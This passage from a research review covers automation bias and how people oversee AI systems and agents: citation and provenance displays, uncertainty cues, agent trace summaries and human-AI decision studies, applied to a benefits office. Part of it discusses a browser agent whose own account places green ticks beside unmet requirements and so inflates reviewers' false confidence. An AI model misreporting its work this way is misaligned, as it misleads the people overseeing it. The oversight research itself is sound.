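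In the first experiment, 90 people whose jobs involved data analysis rated ten true statements from −3 (very inaccurate) to +3 (very accurate). The average rating was 0.93 among the third who saw only the statements, 2.44 among the third who also saw the program code with its output, and 2.55 among the third who saw the panel with the steps. Code raised belief in the statements almost as much as the panel did, even though 17 of the 30 people who saw the code were beginners at programming or had never done any. The code group did not report understanding the chatbot's steps significantly better than the people who saw no explanation. Some of them were probably reassured by code they could not read.

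In the second experiment, which had 90 new participants, four of the ten statements were false. One was that email brought in roughly 45% of visits by people aged 45 to 70, but the calculation had omitted the age filter and covered everybody. The average rating for false statements was 1.63 without an explanation, 0.03 with code and −2.17 with the panel.

The panel marked each false statement and the discrepancy behind it in red, so despite its apparent success, participants only had to believe someone who had already found the error. The code group better shows what visible working can do before anyone has noticed a fault. Its ratings fell a long way, so some people evidently compared the statements with the output, but on average the group ended up undecided about the false ones. These results are all ratings of accuracy, and Law and colleagues acknowledge that they did not measure whether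 anyone made better decisions.

### Marks that are always right

Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2026) report an even larger effect in *Beyond "Made with AI"*. They asked 81 people to read three short texts, on silk, matcha tea and quantum computing, and to rate each from 0 (completely fabricated) to 10 (completely factual). Some of the texts were fluent but made up. The one on silk, for instance, credited an emperor of a "Hua Dynasty" that never existed. Each participant saw one text unmarked, one under a "Made with AI" banner, and one beside a panel showing how many of its claims had been verified, such as 5 out of 5. The researchers call this measure provenance density.

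| | False texts | True texts | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| **No mark** | 6.28 | 5.78 | −0.50 |
| **"Made with AI" banner** | 5.04 | 6.70 | 1.66 |
| **Provenance panel** | 3.93 | 8.08 | 4.15 |

Without a mark, people could not tell false texts from true ones. With the panel, the gap was 1.82 standard deviations, a very large effect for a change in display. But Zhang and colleagues set the panels by hand to show a high score for every true text and nothing for every false one, so participants who believed the panel were always right.

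A working version of the panel would often mislead readers. Zhang and colleagues ran their automatic score on 200 answers from a language model, 41 of which another model had judged false. The score would have ranked a true and a false answer correctly about 54% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. One reason is that a search for evidence finds many web pages supporting popular misconceptions. Zhang and colleagues describe the experiment with readers as an upper bound.

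The experiment's design may also have widened the gap. The only false text anyone saw with a panel was about matcha, while the false texts without a mark covered both silk and matcha. If the invented facts about matcha were easier to doubt, some of the low rating was due to the topic.

The experiment did not test how people behave when the panel is wrong, which is what a review office most needs to know. The results give some reason to worry. If a correct mark can move ratings by several points, a full panel beside a false claim could well leave readers worse off than no panel. The benefits office would face the same risk if someone labelled a guess as sourced, and the risk would grow as the director learned to rely on the labels.

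### Lower trust, same text

*PaperTrail* (Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues, 2026) describes what is probably the closest display to a file of labelled statements. The system, also called PaperTrail, splits a language model's answer into separate claims and compares them with claims in a set of research papers. It then shows the user which claims the papers support, which have no support, and which claims in the papers the answer left out. Showing omissions is unusual and valuable, because a reader can't notice them by rereading the answer.

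Twenty-six scientists and engineers at NASA each edited two AI-written drafts of about 300 words on Mars exploration, with roughly 20 minutes for each. They used PaperTrail for one draft and an ordinary interface for the other, in which clicking a citation opened the source passage.

Trust in the language model fell from 4.22 with ordinary citations to 3.68 with PaperTrail, on a scale from 1 to 7. Confidence in the edited text was 4.27 and 4.05, which is not a significant difference. To measure reliance, Martin-Boyle and colleagues counted the words that a participant had added, deleted or replaced, and calculated

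reliance = 1 − (number of word changes ÷ length of the longer version)

leaving out very common words. A value of 1 means that the draft survived untouched. The average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail. People who had just seen that some claims lacked support therefore edited about as much as people who had not.

PaperTrail may still have helped participants catch more errors. Martin-Boyle and colleagues did not count the errors left in the final texts, and the number of words changed is a poor measure of accuracy, because a participant can remove a false sentence by changing few words or rewrite half the draft for style without correcting anything. With 26 participants, the experiment could also have missed a modest difference. The researchers had excluded another 12 who finished, for reasons such as rushing through the tasks or giving up on the slow system.

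Trust is also a less reliable guide to behaviour than it seems. With ordinary citations, participants who trusted the model more also edited less, with a correlation of 0.57, but with PaperTrail the correlation was 0.06. A trust questionnaire might therefore predict reviewers' behaviour fairly well with one interface but be useless with another.

Lack of time is the most obvious explanation for the unchanged editing, and more than half of the participants mentioned it. One wrote, "I depended on the AI more because of the short time constraint". Participants also rated PaperTrail as significantly less usable, and some complained about small nested windows on a laptop screen. Acting on doubts takes effort. If opening and reading a source takes three minutes, a director with two hours can check 40 of the 400 statements in her file and must take the other 360 on trust, however carefully someone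 has labelled them.

### A process that looks reasonable

AI agents pose a similar problem, because they leave a long record of steps that someone has to read. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) ran three studies at Microsoft Research on an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser. Each study had 12 participants, all employees of a large technology firm.

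In the first study, people used the agent with its existing display, which lists every action and keeps screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save by buying annual aquarium passes instead of daily tickets. Of 12 completed attempts, 10 gave a wrong result. The most common error, which affected six participants, was that the agent failed to find the price for a child and estimated it. Three of the six participants noticed, but none of those three reached the correct answer. Participants complained that the record was long and repetitive.

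The second study tested three shorter summaries of tasks that the agent had already finished. One was a flowchart of the agent's steps. Another was a text with citations that opened the relevant screenshots. The third listed the requirements for a correct answer, ticked those the agent had met, and then listed the assumptions the agent had made.

| | Wrong answers identified | Right answers accepted | Average time on wrong answers |
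|---|---|---|---|
| **Flowchart** | 39% | 92% | 427 s |
| **Citations** | 52% | 83% | 294 s |
| **Requirements and assumptions** | 65% | 100% | 542 s |

This ranking gives some support for showing reviewers the assumptions, but the evidence is weak. The percentages for wrong answers correspond to 9, 12 and 15 trials out of 23. Each summary was tested on different tasks, so the errors paired with the list of requirements may have been easier to spot. Participants could also answer that they had too little information, and the researchers decided only after the study had begun to count this as correct for some tasks. Participants also took the longest with the list, partly because they felt lost without the agent's steps and went back to the full record to find them.

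Participants who accepted wrong answers repeatedly wrote that the agent's approach looked reasonable. One explained that the steps "seem logical, so I would believe it is correct". A flowchart encourages this judgement because it shows that the agent visited a sensible website but not whether it read the right line there. The benefits program's steps would also look reasonable in a flowchart, which would not show the director that a payroll record might be ten weeks old.

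### Faster, surer and no better at catching errors

In their third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues combined the full record with a list of requirements and assumptions, and linked each entry to the steps and screenshots it depended on. Each requirement had a green tick if the agent had met it, a yellow question mark if that was unknown, or a red cross if the evidence contradicted it. Twelve new participants each judged eight finished answers, four with the original display and four with the new one. Half the answers in each set were wrong.

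In the study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues, when participants found an error, they found it faster with the new display (Hedges' *g* = −0.65, where *g* is the difference in standard deviations). Overall accuracy hardly changed, at 77% compared with 73% (*g* = 0.18). When participants missed an error, they were more confident with the new display that the wrong answer was right (*g* = 0.85).

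Accuracy here combines the wrong answers that people caught with the right answers that they accepted. The published averages are detailed enough to separate the two, and doing so makes the new display look less helpful:

| | Original display | New display |
|---|---|---|
| **Wrong answers caught** | 13 of 24 | 13 of 24 |
| **Right answers rejected** | 2 of 24 | 0 of 24 |
| **Average time when an error was caught** | 271 s | 230 s |
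| **Confidence when an error was missed (1–7)** | 3.64 | 4.82 |

Participants caught 54% of the errors with each display. The whole gain in accuracy came from two correct answers that they rejected with the original display but accepted with the new one. They missed 11 errors with each display, and they felt more confident about the ones they missed with the new display.

The study had only twelve participants, so it cannot establish much. The 95% confidence interval for the gain in speed includes zero, and the interval for overconfidence begins at about zero. The interval for overall accuracy runs from −0.52 to 0.94, so the display might improve accuracy considerably or reduce it somewhat. Participants could also use a web browser, and many repeated the agent's task themselves, which may have hidden a difference that would appear among reviewers with less time.

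Even so, the extra confidence is plausible, because the researchers assigned the ticks according to the agent's own account. If the agent had wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the participant saw a green tick beside it. Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues suspect that these ticks contributed to the false confidence. An office would reproduce this arrangement if it let a language model both write the review file and choose the labels.

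Participants also tended to check whatever was easy to check. They redid the arithmetic or compared a screenshot with the text beside it, found no problem, and overlooked an error elsewhere. One said they could verify particular facts but could not tell whether the agent's search had been complete. Similarly, a director can confirm that 940 out of 1,000 is 94% without learning whether 12 irregular earners were enough.

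### Showing how uncertain an answer is

Researchers have tested displays of how uncertain a language model is about its own answer, which are the closest thing to an unresolved statement tested in a larger experiment. In *Not All Uncertainty Is Equal*, Villavicencio, Pan and Wang (2026) gave 192 people eight hard medical questions, each with an AI answer. Half of the AI answers were wrong. All the participants had degrees and none worked in medicine. They could open links in the answer or search the web before deciding.

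A quarter of the participants saw no sign of uncertainty. Another quarter saw a bar with one score for the whole answer. The third group saw a diagram of the arguments for and against the answer, each with its own score. The last group saw individual words shaded in red, with darker shading for words the model had been less certain of.

None of the displays improved accuracy. It was 65.7% without a display, 61.7% with the bar, 64.6% with the diagram and 64.8% with shaded words, and these differences were not significant. The time people took did not differ significantly either.

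Shading words to show doubt made people agree with the AI more often, in 73.0% of cases instead of 67.4%. Agreement rose by about six percentage points whether the answer was right or wrong, so people became more willing to accept answers in general, as they did with explanations in Kim and colleagues' experiment. This is an odd effect for a display of doubt. Perhaps participants assumed the unshaded words, which were the majority, had been confirmed.

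People who saw the diagram checked less. They opened links in 31.8% of cases, compared with 55.7% for people without a display, and searched the web in 24.7%, compared with 34.2%. But they targeted their searches better, searching in 33.9% of cases when the AI was wrong and 15.7% when it was right. People without a display showed no significant difference between the two. Searching less may have cancelled out the benefit of better targeting, because fewer searches would mean fewer chances to find an error. People who saw the diagram were also less confident in their own answers (3.96 out of 5, compared with 4.25).

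These results are stronger evidence about these particular scores than about showing doubt in general. The model produced the scores itself, and language models are often overconfident. The shading reflected how likely the model had been to choose a word, and a model can assign high probability to the words in a false sentence. The three displays also used different calculations of uncertainty, so the experiment cannot isolate the effect of the level of detail.

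Other experiments have had better results. Martin-Boyle and colleagues cite one in which uncertainty cues reduced over-reliance and another in which highlighting helped users catch errors. In a third they cite, such cues reduced over-reliance but often took extra time and did not reliably help people accept the right answers. Wording also seems to matter. In an experiment that Villavicencio and colleagues describe, people relied less on wrong answers that began "I'm not sure, but", while an impersonal statement of uncertainty had less effect.

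A good unresolved entry differs from all of these cues because it names the missing fact and the person who has to find it. The director can act on "The data manager has not yet counted the claimants with irregular earnings", whereas a red word only gives her cause for concern. This seems a good reason to expect such entries to help more, but none of these experiments tested one.

### Statements without a mark

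If an office puts warnings on only some statements, readers may conclude that a statement without one is safe. In *The Implied Truth Effect* (2020), Gordon Pennycook and colleagues found that when some false news headlines carried a warning, people rated the false headlines without one as more accurate than they did when no headline had a warning.

In a study by Kim and colleagues, one participant called an answer without links a "red flag", and 29 wrote that they had rejected an answer from Theta, the AI system, because it gave no sources. Likewise, two participants in the third study by Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues became suspicious when the display listed few or no assumptions, because they thought it had probably left some out.

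The difference may arise because readers take an unmarked statement as cleared when the marks are warnings, and as doubtful when the marks show support. A review file has both kinds of mark, "unresolved" as a warning and "sourced" as support, so it is hard to predict how the director would read a statement with neither. In a second experiment, Pennycook and colleagues also marked some true headlines as verified. The misplaced belief in unmarked headlines disappeared, apparently because people could now see that nobody had checked them. A small office that labels only the dozen statements behind its recommendation could get the same benefit by writing "not yet checked" beside the others.

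### Which of the three statuses has the best support

The evidence is strongest for showing the sources of statements. Kim and colleagues' experiment is the only one of these experiments in which a display led people to catch more errors and wrongly reject fewer right answers without telling them where the errors were. The benefit was modest, since participants who saw links without an explanation still accepted 68% of the wrong answers. It also depends on the sources being good and on people opening them.

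The case for labelling interpretive statements is weaker. Participants in the trace studies liked the lists of assumptions, and some used them to find errors, but the controlled comparison found no increase in errors caught. Interpretive entries consist mostly of explanations, and explanations made people accept wrong answers more often. None of these studies compared the same inference with and without a label identifying it as one. The label might counteract the persuasive effect of the reasoning, but it is equally possible that readers would skip the label and be persuaded anyway.

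Marking statements as unresolved has the least evidence behind it as a way to catch errors. Signs of doubt lowered trust in one experiment and confidence in another, with no measured increase in errors caught. They had large effects on ratings only when the researchers had made sure that every mark was correct. The better argument for recording what is unknown, which comes from engineering, is that a named person can then be required to find out.

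None of these studies tests all three statuses together or concerns a decision to grant authority. Their participants judged finished answers, statements or drafts, usually within minutes and with nothing at stake. The director has to judge how a program will treat people whose cases do not exist yet. She has more time and more reason to open a source than the participants did, but some of her colleagues may have spent a year on the project and expect her to approve it.

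The director also has more choices than most participants in these studies, who could only accept or reject an answer. She can respond to an unresolved entry by narrowing the grant of authority or postponing it. Either step could protect claimants even if the labels did not help her catch any errors, but none of the studies offered those options, so it is unknown whether reviewers would use them.

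## How often reviewers accept a system's mistakes

A caseworker who approves a wrongful suspension may have been misled by the system, or she might have made the same mistake without it. To distinguish between these, researchers need a comparison group that does the same work without the system. Many experiments on automation bias did not include such a group, but one of the best-known early ones did.

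### An aid that helped and misled

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick (1999), in *Does automation bias decision-making?*, compared people who had a computerised aid in a simulated flight with people who didn't. Skitka's report to NASA, *Automation*, gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment. Eighty students had to keep a moving target centred with a joystick and press a button whenever their aircraft passed a marker on a map or a gauge drifted into its red zone. For half of them, an aid announced these events and recommended a response. These students knew that the aid could be wrong but that the map and gauges were always right.

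Each student faced 100 events. The aid gave no alert for six of them and a wrong instruction for six others. Students with the aid missed 41% of the events without an alert, while students working without the aid missed 3% of the same events. Students with the aid also followed 65% of the wrong instructions, and only one of them followed none.

Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics* (2000) took the results as a reason for alarm about modern cockpits. Yet the students with the aid did better overall:

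| Average number of correct responses | With the aid | Without it | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **88 ordinary events** | 83.0 | 71.9 | +11.2 |
| **6 events the aid missed** | 3.6 | 5.8 | −2.3 |
| **6 events with a wrong instruction** | 2.1 | 6.0 | −3.9 |
| **All 100 events** | 88.7 | 83.7 | +5.0 |

The 6.0 follows from the other published figures. The aid failed at about one event in eight. If the students had behaved the same way with a worse aid, it would have stopped helping once it failed at about one event in five. This comparison treats every event as equally important, which would be wrong in a real cockpit, where missing an engine fire is far worse than missing a map marker.

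The students underestimated the aid. It announced 94% of the events, but their average estimate was 81%. Those who thought it gave more wrong instructions followed fewer of them, but general scepticism wasn't enough to prevent mistakes. Students who felt the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map made more errors of both kinds. Skitka asked about this afterwards, so some students may have been explaining their mistakes to themselves.

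Professional pilots can also accept a system's mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues describe a 1992 simulation of an engine fire in which an automated checklist told pilots to shut down the wrong engine, and 75% of the pilots who used it did. With a traditional checklist, 25% made the same mistake, so automation bias explains at most 50 of the 75 percentage points.

### Where the attention goes

Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey (2010), in *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, attributed both complacency and automation bias to how people divide their attention. Someone with several tasks gives less attention to one that a machine usually handles well. If nothing goes wrong, this seems sensible, and the person may give that task even less attention. In early experiments by Parasuraman's group, people missed many failures of an automated monitor while busy with other tasks, but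 caught nearly all of them when they had nothing else to do.

Divided attention cannot fully explain automation bias. A 2017 review that Jovchevski and colleagues cite found the bias in people with only one task, such as interpreting heart traces or looking for cancer in scans. Giving a caseworker fewer files would probably help, but she could still defer to the program.

### The same mistake from a colleague or an AI

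People also accept mistakes from other people. *Why do experts miss AI's errors?* (Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos, 2026) tested whether teachers treat a wrong mark differently when they think an AI gave it. Each of 1,339 teachers in Greece saw one piece of student work with a suggested mark of 5 out of 10 and a list showing which of the five answers were right. For some teachers, four answers were right, so the fair mark was 8 and the suggestion was too harsh. For the others, only one was right, so the fair mark was 2 and the suggestion was too lenient. The researchers randomly attributed the suggested mark to a colleague or to an AI system.

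| Average distance from the fair mark, in points | "Colleague" | "AI" | Adjusted difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Suggestion too harsh** | 1.38 | 1.58 | 0.30 (0.10 to 0.50) |
| **Suggestion too lenient** | 1.93 | 1.81 | −0.11 (−0.63 to 0.41) |

Teachers left more of a harsh error in place when they thought it came from an AI than when they thought it came from a colleague. Goulas and colleagues measured how far the teachers' marks were from the fair mark. After adjustment, the difference between the two groups was 22% of the distance for a colleague's mark. The unadjusted averages differed by 14%. Neither percentage is the share of teachers who missed the error.

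A teacher who kept the suggested 5 would have been three points off. By that standard, teachers removed only about half of the harsh error on average, whichever label they saw, and less than half of the lenient error. Most of the remaining error also appeared when the suggestion was labelled as a colleague's. No group marked the work without a suggestion, so some of the remaining error may reflect disagreement among teachers about what a fair mark is rather than deference.

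It is unclear why the label mattered only for harsh marks. Goulas and colleagues think teachers saw harshness as a sign of competence in an AI. Their evidence is weak, because teachers rated the graders only after deciding on a mark, and they rated the AI as less able than a colleague in both situations. If the pattern holds elsewhere, it is bad news for the benefits office, because a wrongful suspension is a harsh error.

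The effect was clearest among teachers who were under 51, had a postgraduate degree, taught humanities or felt confident with technology. Goulas and colleagues advise caution because the confidence intervals for some of these groups overlap with those for other teachers. But the result does not support choosing an office's most technologically confident staff as overseers.

### Effort, attitude and the kind of mistake

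The *International AI Safety Report 2026* cites a larger experiment as evidence that people correct an AI less often when correcting takes effort. In the experiment, reported in *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025), 2,784 online workers checked greenhouse gas figures against tables from company reports. The workers thought an AI had extracted the figures, but the researchers had prepared them by hand. Each worker saw ten figures, and the results come from the last seven, four of which were wrong.

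Half of the workers had to enter the correct value whenever they rejected a figure, while the others only had to click "incorrect". Those who had to enter a value accepted more wrong figures but rejected fewer correct ones. Their accuracy was 68%, compared with 66% for the others, but this difference disappeared after statistical adjustment. In signal detection terms, the extra work seems to have raised the criterion *c* without making workers much worse at telling correct figures from wrong ones.

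A higher criterion can do harm even if overall accuracy stays the same. If a caseworker can approve a benefit suspension with one click but must write a paragraph to block it, she will probably block fewer suspensions, and more claimants might wrongly lose their rent money.

The kind of mistake mattered much more. Workers caught 82% of simple slips, such as two swapped digits, and about 77% of figures from the wrong year or category. They caught only 31% of mistakes when spotting them required understanding the rules for what counts as a company's emissions. In another case the figure was right, but only someone who knew those rules well could tell, and just 21% accepted it. These workers probably didn't know the rules well enough. Beck and colleagues had no group that worked without suggestions, so they cannot show how many of these mistakes the workers would have made alone.

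A week or more before the task, 1,230 of the workers had answered a survey about AI and automation. Those with a favourable view accepted more wrong figures and were less accurate than the sceptics, even after adjustment for age, sex, ethnicity and time spent. The sceptics also rejected more correct figures, but they were more accurate overall because more than half of the figures were wrong. With a system that is wrong 5% of the time, the same suspicion could easily lower accuracy.

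A £0.75 bonus for the most accurate tenth of workers had no clear effect, perhaps because it was so small. It also made little difference whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong. Earlier studies cited by Beck and colleagues found that people rely more on a system that has performed well, particularly if they see its strengths before its weaknesses, but three examples may be too few to change someone's opinion of AI.

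Reviewing time was also a poor sign of whether a worker had noticed a mistake. Workers spent an average of 54 seconds on wrong figures and 55 on correct ones. After adjustment, those who took longer over the whole task caught more errors, but they also rejected more correct figures. A manager looking only at timestamps could probably identify staff who click through without reading, but not those who read the table and misunderstand it.

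### Wrong advice to trained doctors

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a randomised trial in Pakistan in mid-2025 with 44 physicians who had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o, a language model. Half of the physicians received the recommendations unchanged. For the other half, the researchers inserted errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of the participants used the recommendations, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

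The physicians with unchanged advice scored 84.9% for diagnostic reasoning, and those with some flawed advice scored 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). For the most likely diagnosis alone, the scores were 90.5% and 76.1%. Both groups received the same advice on three cases. If they did equally well on those, the difference on the other three would be about twice as large.

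Not all of this difference is automation bias. Physicians who received wrong advice also lacked the correct advice the other group had, so they might have scored lower even if they had ignored the model and relied on their own knowledge. The trial would have needed a third group without the model to separate the effect of wrong advice from the lack of correct advice. It also had no untrained physicians, so the course may have reduced the harm without removing it.

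The researchers wrote the errors themselves, so the trial measured how physicians respond to a mistake, not how often a model makes one. Language models have improved since ChatGPT-4o and may make fewer mistakes of this kind, but physicians who get used to a better model could well find its rare mistakes harder to notice.

### Not looking, and looking without being persuaded

In most of these experiments, reviewers had access to evidence that the system was wrong. The teachers had the list of right and wrong answers, and the workers had the emissions table on the same screen. This doesn't prove that those who accepted the system's mistakes saw the evidence and deferred anyway, which Jovchevski and colleagues call strong automation bias. They may not have read the evidence, or may have looked at the right number without understanding what it meant.

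Interviewing reviewers afterwards may not show whether they checked the system's output. In *Automation Bias*, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues had professional pilots fly simulated flights in which the automation sometimes failed. When the pilots later described their decisions, they often "remembered" expected cues that had not been present. A caseworker could similarly believe that she had checked the payroll date when she had not.

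Jovchevski and colleagues describe research by Skitka's group that suggests people accept a system's mistakes for different reasons depending on how easy the relevant information is to see. When all of it was easy to see, people who believed that computers make better decisions were much more likely to follow a recommendation that contradicted that information. When people had to look for the information, this belief mattered less, and their vigilance and effort mattered more.

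People sometimes accept a system's mistakes even when they have evidence against them. DHInsights reports an experiment by the psychologist Aranzazu Viñas and colleagues in which doctors judged how well a treatment worked for patients whom an AI had classified. Patients healed equally often without the treatment. The doctors failed to notice that it did nothing, even though they could see that their patients had not healed, and they did no better than lay people in an earlier study. In the 2003 Iraq War, the US Army's Patriot missile system shot down a British and an American aircraft, killing three aircrew. Jovchevski and colleagues recount that the operators followed the system's threat classification although they had noticed that some of its displays were wrong.

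### Experts and the opposite mistake

Students and online workers may be easier to mislead than people who know the work. In *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks*, Ziadeh and Knoche (2025) reviewed research on AI systems that explain their recommendations, and found that studies disagree about whether experts in a field show automation bias. Experts rely less on a system's explanation of a single recommendation because they can often decide from the raw data. This might make them harder to mislead, but does not prove it. Ziadeh and Knoche also criticise researchers for testing systems without a realistic context or the intended users.

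Experienced reviewers also accept a system's mistakes. Jovchevski and colleagues cite a 2023 study in which wrong suggestions from an AI made radiologists at every level of experience less accurate at reading mammograms, although the least experienced were the most likely to follow them. Among pilots, by contrast, those with more experience were more prone to errors of omission.

In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts estimated whether the share of tumour cells in a tissue sample was above 25%, then saw an AI's estimate and could change their answer. They switched from a right answer to a wrong one in 38 of 560 assessments, about 7%, and made the opposite switch in 29. On this measure the advice did slightly more harm than good, even though the rate of harmful switches looks low. Time pressure did not make harmful switches more common, but it seemed to make the resulting estimates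 less accurate.

The 7% is not comparable with the 65% of wrong instructions that Skitka's students followed. The 7% is a share of all assessments, including those where the AI was right, while the 65% is a share of only the cases where the aid was wrong. The pathologists had also committed to an answer before they saw the advice. The 1,053 paid testers approved most of the dangerous commands planted among their prompts, and this result, like the 65%, excludes the cases where there was no mistake to catch.

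People also reject good advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared members of the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants answered first and could switch after receiving advice. Both groups rejected correct advice significantly more often than they accepted wrong advice, and the rate of automation bias was at most 9%. The study covered only errors of commission, so it cannot show how often people miss a problem because the system does not flag it.

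Similarly, in medicine, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues found in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (2023) that radiologists gave too little weight to an AI's predictions. In *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (2024), physicians with access to a language model did not reason significantly better than those with conventional resources, and the model alone outscored both groups. The physicians with access to the model must have ignored or failed to obtain advice that would have helped them. The same reviewer can reject a sound recommendation on a familiar kind of case and accept a faulty one on an unfamiliar kind.

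### When adding a person lowers accuracy

*When combinations of humans and AI are useful* (Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, 2024) pooled 106 experiments that had measured people alone, an AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did a little worse than the better of the two alone (Hedges' *g* = −0.23, 95% confidence interval −0.39 to −0.07), but considerably better than people alone (*g* = 0.64).

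Combining people with AI tended to reduce performance when the task was to make a decision, and had significantly better results when the task was to create something. It improved performance when people alone were better than the AI, and reduced it when the AI alone was better. *AI-assisted teams outperform AI-led teams but not human-only teams* (Brodeur, Valenta and colleagues, 2026) compared teams that checked whether social science research could be reproduced, a task at which people are still strong, and its result is consistent with this pattern.

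The catch rate and false rejection rate explain how a reviewer can make a good system worse. Suppose a system is right in a share *a* of cases and each case has only two possible answers. If a reviewer has a catch rate *C* and a false rejection rate *F*, then

combined accuracy = *a* × (1 − *F*) + (1 − *a*) × *C*

and the combination beats the system alone only if

(1 − *a*) × *C* > *a* × *F*

If a caseworker catches half of a program's mistakes and wrongly rejects 5% of its correct proposals, her review raises accuracy from 80% to 86%, but would lower it from 95% to about 93%. The more accurate program gives her fewer mistakes to catch and more correct proposals to wrongly reject.

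The meta-analysis is therefore not direct evidence of automation bias. A human-AI combination can fall short of a good AI because people accept its mistakes or because they overrule it when it is right, and the pooled result does not show which happened. Measuring accuracy also gives equal weight to wrongful suspensions and wrongful refusals to suspend, so the caseworker in the second example could still be worth having if wrongful suspensions do much more harm.

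### From single recommendations to a grant of authority

None of these experiments tested a decision to grant authority either, so any prediction about the director of the benefits office has to be based on the conditions she shares with their participants.

Some causes of automation bias should be weaker for this reviewer. She can take a week to read the file, and she doesn't have to track a target with a joystick while doing so. Because she makes only one decision, she also can't become less attentive after a run of correct outputs. But the teachers made only one decision each and still left much of the error uncorrected, so a reviewer can defer without having formed a habit of it.

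Other conditions are less favourable. A flaw that would make the program unfit to act alone would probably resemble the mistakes that only 31% of Beck and colleagues' workers caught, rather than a typing error. It might be a rule that treats a late payroll record as proof of employment. The director knows more about benefits than those workers knew about emissions, but she may know less than they did about how the system produced its results. She could also lean towards approval because signing takes a minute, whereas refusing may require written reasons, a difficult meeting with the vendor and another trial.

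The director may also defer to people more than to the program. She reads the analyst's recommendation, which is based on the work of a project team she knows. The teachers corrected a harsh mark they were told was a colleague's only about halfway, so she could miss a serious fault even without any particular trust in machines. An office that worries only about trust in AI might overlook this.

Her experience with the program could mislead her in a way these experiments did not examine. For years, the program has flagged cases and caseworkers have caught some of its mistakes. If few claimants complained, that is partly because of the caseworkers, and giving the program authority would remove them. To judge the program on its own, she would need to know how often its flags were wrong before anyone corrected them.

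Relying on a single approval also concentrates the risk. If outdated payroll records would cause 100 wrongful suspensions a year, caseworkers who catch half of them protect about 50 people. A director with an even chance of noticing the flaw before she approves the system protects either all 100 or none. The average is the same, but the office cannot estimate from one approval how often she catches flaws, and if she misses this one, there may be no one left to notice it.

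The experiments apply more directly to the human review that remains after the program is given authority. If the program still refers unclear cases to a caseworker, she will judge single recommendations under time pressure, much as the participants did. Mistakes in those cases also take the most knowledge to spot, so the office should not assume that she will catch most of the ones the director missed.

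## Arranging the review so that reviewers judge for themselves

The benefits office can't stop a confident recommendation from influencing its staff, but it can decide who reviews the program, what they see first, what they must do before signing, how long they have, and what happens if they refuse. Researchers have tested some of these arrangements, while others are plausible but untested.

### Who reviews

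The caseworker who has used the program longest may have learned to make the same mistakes it does, even though her knowledge of its quirks makes her the obvious reviewer. *Warning people about the risk of AI error* (Vicente and Matute, 2026) reports three experiments in which people diagnosed an invented disease from pictures of tissue. Each picture contained dark and light cells, and the diagnosis depended only on which colour was more common. An AI recommended a diagnosis for each of the first 60 pictures and was wrong about the 10 that had the same narrow majority of one colour. Participants then judged another 25 pictures without the AI.

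In the third experiment, a group that never had the AI misjudged 4% of the difficult pictures in the first phase and 6% in the second. People who had the AI and no warning misjudged 35% with its advice and 24% once it was removed, so they kept making some of the AI's mistakes. The second phase began only minutes after the first, and the experiment can't show what happens after years of use. Real caseworkers also hear from angry claimants when they are wrong, which might correct their judgment.

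Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, expect the damage to grow over time. They build on the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge's 1983 observation that the more a machine does, the less practice its operators get and the less prepared they are to step in. Mitchell and colleagues add that developers often train AI systems on people's feedback, so the next version may learn to repeat mistakes that a worn-out overseer approved. They recommend rotating overseers, training them to recognise fatigue and preserving their skill in the underlying work. Their position paper doesn't test these measures.

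The benefits office could keep its caseworkers in practice by having each decide 20 cases a month without seeing the program's flag. At 14 minutes a case, this would take each caseworker just under five hours a month. The office would have to hide the flag, because the exercise would fail if caseworkers looked it up.

### Warnings

A warning takes almost no effort to give. In the first experiment by Vicente and Matute, 175 students each read either that 20% of the AI's recommendations were wrong, that 80% were correct, or nothing about its accuracy. In the other two, which had 198 and 243 online participants, some people read a general warning that AI systems can be biased and make mistakes. The table shows how often people misjudged the kind of picture that the AI got wrong.

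| Message | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| **Experiment 1:** "20% wrong" | 13% | 7% |
| "80% correct" | 20% | 13% |
| No figure | 29% | 19% |
| **Experiment 2:** general warning | 17% | 14% |
| No warning | 30% | 28% |
| **Experiment 3:** general warning | 32% | 15% |
| No warning | 35% | 24% |
| General warning, but never any AI | 4% | 6% |

The "20% wrong" message worked better than giving no figure, though the difference was statistically significant only in the second half of the phase with the AI. Vicente and Matute conclude that it is better to emphasise errors than accuracy. Their data only weakly support this, because the difference between the "20% wrong" and "80% correct" groups was not significant.

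The general warning cut errors by almost half in the second experiment, and the benefit remained after the AI was removed. In the third, the same warning made hardly any difference while people had the AI. Afterwards, the warned group made fewer errors than the unwarned group, but the difference wasn't significant. Vicente and Matute still count this as a protective effect, because the unwarned group differed significantly from people who had never had the AI, while the warned group no longer did. This is weaker evidence than a clear difference between the warned and unwarned groups. Weighted by number of participants, the two experiments average roughly 8 fewer errors per 100 wrong recommendations with the warning.

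The warnings had no visible downside, since people rarely rejected correct advice with or without them. But people can know that a system makes mistakes and still fail to notice a particular one. In the first experiment, the students who got no figure estimated afterwards that the AI had been wrong 22% of the time. Their estimate was the closest of the three groups' to the true 17%, yet they had followed the AI's mistakes most often.

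A warning might therefore help more if it specified where the mistakes occur, for example "The program is often wrong about people who lost a job in the last ten weeks." Vicente and Matute did not test this kind of warning.

### Deciding before seeing the recommendation

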